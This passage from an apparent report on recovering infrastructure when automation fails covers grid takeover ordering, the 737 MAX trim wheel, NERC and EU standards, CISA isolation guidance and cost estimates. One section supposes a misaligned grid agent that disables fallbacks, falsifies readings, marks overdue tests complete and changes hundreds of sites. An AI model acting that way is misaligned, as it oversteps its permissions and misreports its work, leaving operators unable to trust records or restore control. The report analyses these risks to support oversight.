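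People therefore can't direct every device that software can, but they seldom need to reproduce the software's solution, because a cruder one will do if it is safe. For example, they could lower the flow on the line or disconnect a few large users and leave the home batteries alone.

Settings that depend on one another are more troublesome. Suppose a power line is at its limit of 1,000 megawatts. Software has raised the output of a power station, which adds 200 megawatts to the line, and has adjusted a phase-shifting transformer, a device that steers power between parallel routes, to take 200 megawatts off. If an operator resets the transformer first, the load on the line rises to 1,200 megawatts. Turning down the power station first lowers the load to 800 megawatts, so the operator can then reset the transformer safely.

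There are only two possible orders here, and one is safe. Ten settings can be undone in about 3.6 million orders. Many may be safe, but an operator without the software may not know which. The software could keep a tested list of steps for returning to a simple state, update it after each change, and store it where operators can read it without the software.

Taking over is easiest when engineers choose the corrections in advance, as they do now. *Real-time Curative Actions* proposes a controller that would use continuous measurements to work out its corrections only after a fault, partly because operators will need such corrections more often and the corrections will become more complicated. The controller might cope better with a fault nobody had planned for. But if it stopped halfway through, operators would have no prepared list of corrections for the state it had reached.

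### The Boeing 737 MAX's trim wheel

On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 turned off a faulty automatic system but could not make the manual backup work. The system, MCAS, followed fixed rules and involved no AI. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. On this flight the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

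The pilots could stop MCAS with cutout switches. But as the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) explains, these cut power to the stabiliser's motor, so the pilots' electric trim switches stopped working too. Shortly before the cutout, the pilots had used the trim switches for nine seconds to undo much of what MCAS had done. Making the same correction by hand would have taken nearly 30 turns of a wheel in the cockpit.

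That trim wheel was the only way left to move the stabiliser. Investigators later measured how hard it was to turn, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020). How far an aircraft is "out of trim" means how far its stabiliser is from the position in which the aircraft would fly level without effort from the pilots.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What testers found |
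|---|---|---|
| On the ground | About 9 pounds | Easy |
| 250 knots, in trim | About 15 pounds | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Tiring and jerky |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
| 340 knots, 2.5 units out of trim, as in the accident | 42 to 53 pounds, calculated by Boeing | Beyond the range of the test rig |

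The crew needed about 40 turns of the trim wheel. The first officer tried for about five seconds and said it wasn't working. Investigators believe that a little over a minute later the crew turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing everyone on board.

The pilots' efforts to hold the aircraft level also made the wheel harder to turn. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains that pulling back on the control column increases the force on the tail. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the resulting high speed made the wheel even harder to turn. The crew were therefore close to the position that the takeover argument describes, in which people can barely hold a state and can't leave it.

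The comparison with infrastructure is limited because a faulty sensor put the aircraft in that state, not an optimiser set up to improve efficiency, and because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a pumping station can shut down. The lesson for testing still applies. The wheel would have been easy to turn on a parked aircraft, and a grid company that tests its manual procedures only on a lightly loaded network could be misled in the same way. It should also test them, at least in simulation, from the states its automation normally produces.

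### Limiting automation to what people can undo

Boeing's redesign limited MCAS to nose-down commands that pilots can counter by hand, a rule that would also suit other automation. The FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, describes a cap on the total nose-down movement MCAS can command, set so that pilots can keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. New checklist notes also tell crews that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn. The European regulator EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that the new system automatically stops any unintended nose-down command that the crew could not easily recover from manually.

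Designers can set similar limits on an AI system, because an optimiser uses up only the margin that its limits allow. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes a learning program that relieves overloaded lines by changing the connections in substations. In an improved version, the researchers simulated each possible action together with the loss of each line in a chosen set, and recorded the worst result:

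score of an action = highest loading on any line after that action and the loss of one other line

The program then gives priority to actions with low scores, which favors N-1 security without strictly requiring it. This offers some protection against losing a line but does not protect against losing the program itself.

A designer could prepare for the loss of the program by adding a test that rejects any state that operators with telephones could not make safe in time. In the two-line example, operators could remove 150 megawatts in ten minutes without cutting anyone off, so the limit would be 1,150 megawatts, which keeps half of the 300 megawatts gained through automation. A company that wanted the other half could pay for faster manual responses, such as a standing agreement to stop pumps on request.

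The French grid company RTE already distinguishes between fast and slow corrections. *Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme for large battery storage* (2018) describes a short-term rating, which allows time only for fast actions such as using batteries, and a long-term rating, which covers the period before slower actions take effect. A company can use such ratings to see how much of its power flow depends on equipment that reacts faster than people.

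AI could also make takeover easier. While it is working, it could calculate every few minutes which stations operators should call first if it failed, and send the list to the control room and the sites. After a blackout, it could help plan the restart, but only if the software, or a recent copy of its results, survived whatever caused the outage.

MCAS and KuPilot both act on simple triggers, so much of the argument about manual takeover also applies to conventional automation. AI could make the problem worse by controlling more devices and by choosing combinations that nobody has analyzed. The argument is strongest where the process must keep going, time is short and the automation has made changes that people cannot reverse, and weakest where operators can reduce output and wait, as they can on many grids and pipelines.

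### An agent that pursues its target recklessly

In the cases so far, the software did what its owner wanted until it stopped. A *misaligned* agent pursues something its owner did not intend. Such an agent could make recovery harder even without seeking power or resisting being turned off, which is what much of the concern about these systems is about. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep as much electricity as possible flowing through a network, and the agent treats everything else as an obstacle.

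An AI running a control system might disable a fallback because each return to the ordinary rules interrupts its work. If the company judges it by reports, it might alter readings or mark an overdue test as complete. It might also make small changes at hundreds of sites because each one improves the result a little. Operators would then be left with missing fallbacks, false records and a network that no longer matched their diagrams, even if the AI stopped as soon as someone told it to, and even though it was not trying to prevent a recovery.

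Current evidence that agents exceed their permissions comes from software tests, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a power grid. The AI systems already controlling equipment can do little damage of this kind. The one at ENEOS moves two valves within fixed limits, and the one in the Trane trials could change only 12 settings. An agent with access to a whole network and its records could do far more.

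Recovery time would depend mainly on how many sites the changes had reached. At the travel and work times assumed earlier, ten crews could correct 30 sites in 3.75 hours but would need 37.5 hours for 300. If they could not trust the records and had to spend another half hour checking each site, the 300 sites would take 52.5 hours.

Backups might not help as much as they did at the Polish heat plant, where staff reloaded saved programs within hours of an attack. An agent with legitimate access could have been making changes for months, and the company's routine backups would include them. Staff would need a copy from before the changes began and a record of everything people had properly altered since.

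An owner can prevent much of this through the permissions it grants. An agent that sets cooling temperatures does not need permission to edit the maintenance records or its own fallback rules. The owner can also limit how many sites an agent may change before a person inspects the results. With a limit of 30 sites, the same ten crews could check and correct everything in just over five hours, even if they trusted none of the records.

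## What do regulators require, and is manual capacity worth its cost?

An owner can limit an AI agent's permissions at little expense, but keeping panels, crews and paper diagrams ready for a failure that may never happen costs money every year. A company may stop paying for them unless a regulator objects. The main rules for North American and European grids require restoration plans, backup control and regular tests, but they do not require a company to show that its crews could restore the grid without SCADA.

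### The North American standards

NERC writes reliability standards for North America, and FERC approves them for the United States. Canadian regulators use them too. The three most relevant here are EOP-005, EOP-006 and EOP-008, and the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists the same current versions of them as in the United States.

EOP-005 covers restarting the grid after a blackout. Each transmission company needs a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid over a wider area. According to a FERC summary, the company must verify at least every five years that the plan would work, by analysing real events, running simulations or testing it. A simulation is therefore enough, even one that assumes SCADA works. The company must also keep the plan in its main and backup control rooms, but the copy can be electronic, and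 staff may be unable to open it after a network failure.

Control-room staff train for restoration every year, including on cranking paths and synchronising islands. Field switching staff need only two hours every two calendar years, and only if the plan gives them tasks outside their normal work. A worker who trained at the start of one two-year period and the end of the next would go almost four years between sessions. The Bochum students, who also trained for two hours, forgot much of what they learned within two weeks. Experienced crews should remember more, but the rule covers tasks they rarely perform.

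Under EOP-006, reliability coordinators must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. They choose the scenarios, which can include a loss of SCADA but don't have to.

NERC's standard EOP-008, *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, gives companies two hours to bring backup control into full use. The main and backup systems must not depend on each other. Once a year, the company has to time the transfer and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours, which is longer than the average control-room failure in NERC's records, at a little over an hour.

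If the primary or backup system fails unexpectedly, the standard lets the company run on the other alone, without requiring a second backup. The company's plan must describe how it would manage the risk in the meantime. The company chooses the measures, which could include staffing substations. If it expects the loss to last more than six months, it has six months to submit a plan for replacing what it lost.

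These rules may not change soon. In its draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (August 2026), NERC expects most of its work over the next three years to concern data centres and other computational loads, cloud services, AI tools and reform of how it writes standards. NERC is also postponing its ten-year reviews of existing standards until that reform is complete. The current version of EOP-008 dates from 2017, so its review would otherwise be due around 2027.

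### The European code

The EU's network code on emergency and restoration, a binding regulation adopted by the European Commission (2017), is more specific about equipment. Each transmission company must list the substations essential to its restoration plan, and nearly all must be able to work for at least 24 hours without their main power supply. That is three times the typical minimum battery life at the American companies in the FERC study. Voice communications and critical control-room tools also need 24 hours of backup power. Each company must have a backup control room at a separate location and be able to move there within three hours.

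The code requires companies to test their voice systems, the power supplies of both control rooms and the transfer between the two rooms every year. They must test black-start plants and critical software tools every three years, and backup power at essential substations every five years. Such tests target the kinds of fault that disabled Transelec's SCADA in Chile, but Transelec had not carried them out.

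The European Commission requires a computer simulation of the whole restoration plan at least every five years. Companies test parts of the plan on the live grid only where they consider it necessary. The code calls disconnecting customers to relieve an overload "manual" when an operator gives the order instead of an automatic relay, even if the operator gives it through SCADA.

| Rule | Plan | Drills and tests | Backup power | Proof of running by hand |
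|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-005 | Restoration plan | Yearly training for control-room staff; two hours every two years for some field staff | Black-start plants tested; no minimum hours for substations | Not required |
| EOP-006 | Coordinator's restoration plan | Two drills or simulations a year | Not covered | Not required |
| EOP-008 | Backup control plan | Yearly test of at least two hours | Sources listed in the plan; no minimum hours | Not required |
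| EU network code | Restoration plan | Simulation every five years; live tests where the company sees a need | 24 hours | Not required |

PHMSA's pipeline rule mentions manual operation, though Colonial disputed how much it requires. Britain's restoration standard sets deadlines for restoring power but does not prescribe the method.

### Three months cut off from other networks

Newer guidance is meant to prepare operators for disruptions much longer than a two-hour test. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber defence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, sets two goals for critical infrastructure operators. They should be able to keep critical services running for three months with their vital control systems disconnected from the internet and all other networks, and to rebuild those systems completely.

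Heidi Hutchison, an official at the directorate, explained why the target is three months in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. A company might manage without the link to its billing system for a week or two, but three months would harm the business, so the target forces managers to plan another way to do that work.

CISA launched an American version on 5 May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it asks companies to prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months", assuming that outside connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the control network. It also asks them to identify customers who cannot go without service, such as military bases, and decide how much service those customers need. CISA has begun trial assessments of whether companies can work in isolation. Its regional offices, which will do much of this work, have lost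 many staff, though CISA has permission to hire 329 people for critical vacancies across the agency.

On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed advice, written with the Australians and other partners. This second Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* document describes how a fictional transmission company would disconnect in five stages:

1. It blocks staff working remotely from reaching the control systems.
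2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts every link between the control systems and other company networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company decides beforehand what would trigger each stage, and keeps a paper copy of the plan offline.

A company working in isolation does not have to run its equipment by hand, because its control room can still open breakers and start pumps. Staff take over the exchanges with outside systems, for example by telephoning a neighbouring grid company with figures that a computer used to send. The Danish energy companies that disconnected from the internet in 2023 worked much like this. Manual operation is mainly a fallback, and CISA also recommends practising the switch to it in case isolation fails and attackers disable the equipment.

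Even this limited manual work needs many people over three months. If isolation created ten extra posts staffed around the clock for 13 weeks, the company would need 21,840 hours of work, or about 42 people on 40-hour weeks. At an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost about $1.3 million. Hutchison accepts that companies will also have to pay to redesign their networks, but gives no figure.

The usual objection to isolation is that an intruder may already be inside when the company disconnects. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that isolation is not enough if a company has no control within its own network. He sells products that provide such control, but CISA's own planning assumption supports his point. The program that opened breakers in Kyiv in 2016 could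 run without outside instructions, so cutting the connection would not necessarily have stopped it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives this problem as one reason for being able to rebuild.

Isolation also creates risks. Isolated systems miss security updates, outside specialists can no longer monitor them, and staff carry files in on portable drives that may be infected. Companies with scattered sites may be unable to isolate each one physically because they rely on telecommunications companies for the links between them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises these companies to encrypt those links, strengthen the network boundary and be ready to rebuild quickly.

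None of this guidance is binding. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the American version is not binding but warns that regulators, insurers and courts may judge companies against it after a failure. The July advice uses "must", but only to describe best practice. The Australian directorate cannot enforce it, and the country's Home Affairs department would decide whether to make any of it compulsory.

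### Analogue backups and national exercises

American interest in manual backups grew after the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Behr and Sobczak (2016), in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*, reported that US grid operators had started to learn from the manual recovery there. Congress then passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019 as part of that year's defence bill.

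The Act authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot at the national laboratories, which energy companies could join voluntarily. Researchers were to look for new kinds of weakness in control systems and test ways to protect the most critical equipment, including analogue devices and physical controls that an attacker could not reach through a network. In 2022, a task force created under the Act published a list of 20 categories of weakness, ranging from poorly protected communications to gaps in training. The list helps companies look for problems, but it doesn't measure whether analogue backups shorten a recovery.

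Idaho National Laboratory developed a related method called *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*. A company first chooses the few events that would harm it most, such as the destruction of a large transformer. For each event, it maps the equipment, people and suppliers involved, works out how an attacker could cause it, and changes the design to prevent it or limit the damage, for example by adding a mechanical relay that no network message can override. Florida Power & Light took part in an early trial. The method can show a company where manual controls would be most valuable, and fitting them only there is cheaper than fitting them everywhere. However, it does not produce recovery times that are comparable across companies.

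NERC's GridEx, held every two years since 2011, is the largest exercise of this kind. Grid companies and government agencies across North America respond to a simulated campaign of cyber and physical attacks. GridEx has drawn attention to the need for emergency voice communications, which manual operation depends on. But the players mostly respond to messages describing what has failed, while the real grid runs normally. A player can report sending a crew to a substation without anyone checking whether the key fits or the panel works. GridEx can therefore reveal poor coordination, but it provides little evidence of how fast crews could switch equipment by hand.

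### A second control room, a clean copy or a crew

A company can prepare for losing its control system in three main ways. It can keep staff who can run the equipment by hand, keep an independent backup control system, or keep clean copies and spare parts to rebuild the system from. Which one restores service first depends largely on the number of sites and what has failed there.

The table compares them using this report's earlier assumptions of ten crews, 45 minutes of travel and 30 minutes of manual work per site. The backup control room takes the full two hours EOP-008 allows, then switches one site a minute. For the rebuild, crews spend three hours replacing the RTU at each site.

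| Sites | Crews switch by hand | Backup control room | Crews replace the RTUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 hours | 2.2 hours | 3.75 hours |
| 30 | 3.75 hours | 2.5 hours | 11.25 hours |
| 100 | 12.5 hours | 3.7 hours | 37.5 hours |

With ten sites or fewer, crews finish before the backup control room is ready. With more than ten, some crews need a second round of visits, and the backup control room is ready first. A company that has lost its main control room should therefore send out crews at once, without waiting to see whether the transfer to the backup works. If it does work, the crews will only have made a few unnecessary drives.

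The backup control room is useless, however, if the RTUs or the final links to the substations have failed, as they had in Ukraine and Poland. It can also share a fault with the main control room. EOP-008 requires the two to be independent but also requires the company to keep the backup consistent with the main system. Copying settings to the backup keeps it current but can also copy a mistake or an attacker's changes. Two control rooms that run the same software may have the same flaw even if they share no cables or power supply.

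Crews working at the equipment avoid most of these shared faults, which is the best argument for keeping the crews even where a backup control room would normally be faster. For equipment that is too fast for people to control, such as an inverter, the owner has to choose between a second automatic system and a rebuild.

Rebuilding is quickest when few devices have failed, the hardware still works and someone on site has a clean copy. All three were true for most of the controllers at the smaller Polish heat plant. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping tested copies of software, settings and procedures offline, and storing spare equipment within quick reach of crews. It also suggests deciding in advance on the minimum needed to provide the service, since a company can restore a few functions sooner than a whole network. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*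 (2026), a draft guide from the American standards agency, develops similar recovery measures for factories, using attack scenarios created with industry.

The rebuild times in the table leave out the slowest part, making sure the attackers are gone. They also hold only if the replacement software starts. According to Crowell & Moring, CISA warns companies to check whether their recovery procedures need a licensing server or a connection to the business network, because either may be unavailable in the same crisis.

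Manual operation and rebuilding complement each other. In Ukraine, manual control restored service to customers before the rebuild was finished, and the rebuild eventually let the companies stop paying for the extra labour that manual operation required.

### Testing without causing a blackout

A company can't be sure any of these options works until it has tried it, but a live test can cause the failure it is meant to prepare for. Routine maintenance has caused many of the control-room failures in NERC's records, and it set off Chile's blackout. If a line tripped while a company had SCADA turned off for a drill, the operators would face a real emergency without their screens.

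The EU code forbids tests that endanger the grid. In the July guidance, however, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating all vital systems together, which is the most informative test but also one of the riskiest. A company that disconnects them one at a time may not notice that two of them rely on the same clock or login server.

Companies can get much of the information more safely by splitting the exercise into parts. One team of dispatchers could work from paper and telephones while a second team watched the live screens, ready to stop the drill. Crews could travel to real substations, find the right panel and read the meters without switching anything. They could then operate breakers that were already out of service for maintenance. These exercises would show how long travel, calls and switching take, but not how people would perform under the pressure of a real blackout.

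Even these drills expose crews to the dangers of switching by hand and driving to the sites, sometimes at night if the drill is to be realistic. Practising on dead equipment removes most of the electrical danger and gives crews a chance to find a stiff mechanism or a mislabelled switch before an emergency.

### How much is a saved hour worth?

There is no standard price for manual capacity, but a company or regulator can estimate the most it should spend:

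yearly spending limit = chance of needing it in a year × hours saved × cost of an hour without power

Chile's 2025 blackout gives a rough figure for the last term. The IEA puts its cost at $450 million and its length at about 18 hours, an average of $25 million an hour. If better manual preparation shortened a similar blackout by two hours, it would save $50 million. If Chile lost both its power and its SCADA once in 50 years, that saving would justify spending up to $1 million a year on preparation.

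At $60 an hour, $1 million a year would pay for two days of training for about 1,000 field workers. Keeping permanent staff at 50 unstaffed substations around the clock would take about 210 people and cost roughly $26 million a year. On these numbers, a country should train the crews it already has and maintain its existing panels before it considers staffing substations again.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. An hour saved at the start of a blackout, when everyone is without power, is worth more than an average hour. If manual capacity kept a blackout from lasting two more days at the same hourly cost, it would save $1.2 billion per event and justify spending $24 million a year, nearly enough to pay for the 210 people. The number of hours saved matters as much as the chance of an attack, and companies could measure the hours saved in drills.

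A company making this calculation alone would probably spend too little, because it pays for the crews while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. The fines in Chile came to only about a fifteenth of the blackout's cost, even before a court annulled some of them. A regulator could reduce this underspending by requiring each company to time its crews while they work without SCADA at a sample of substations, and by letting it recover the cost through customers' bills.
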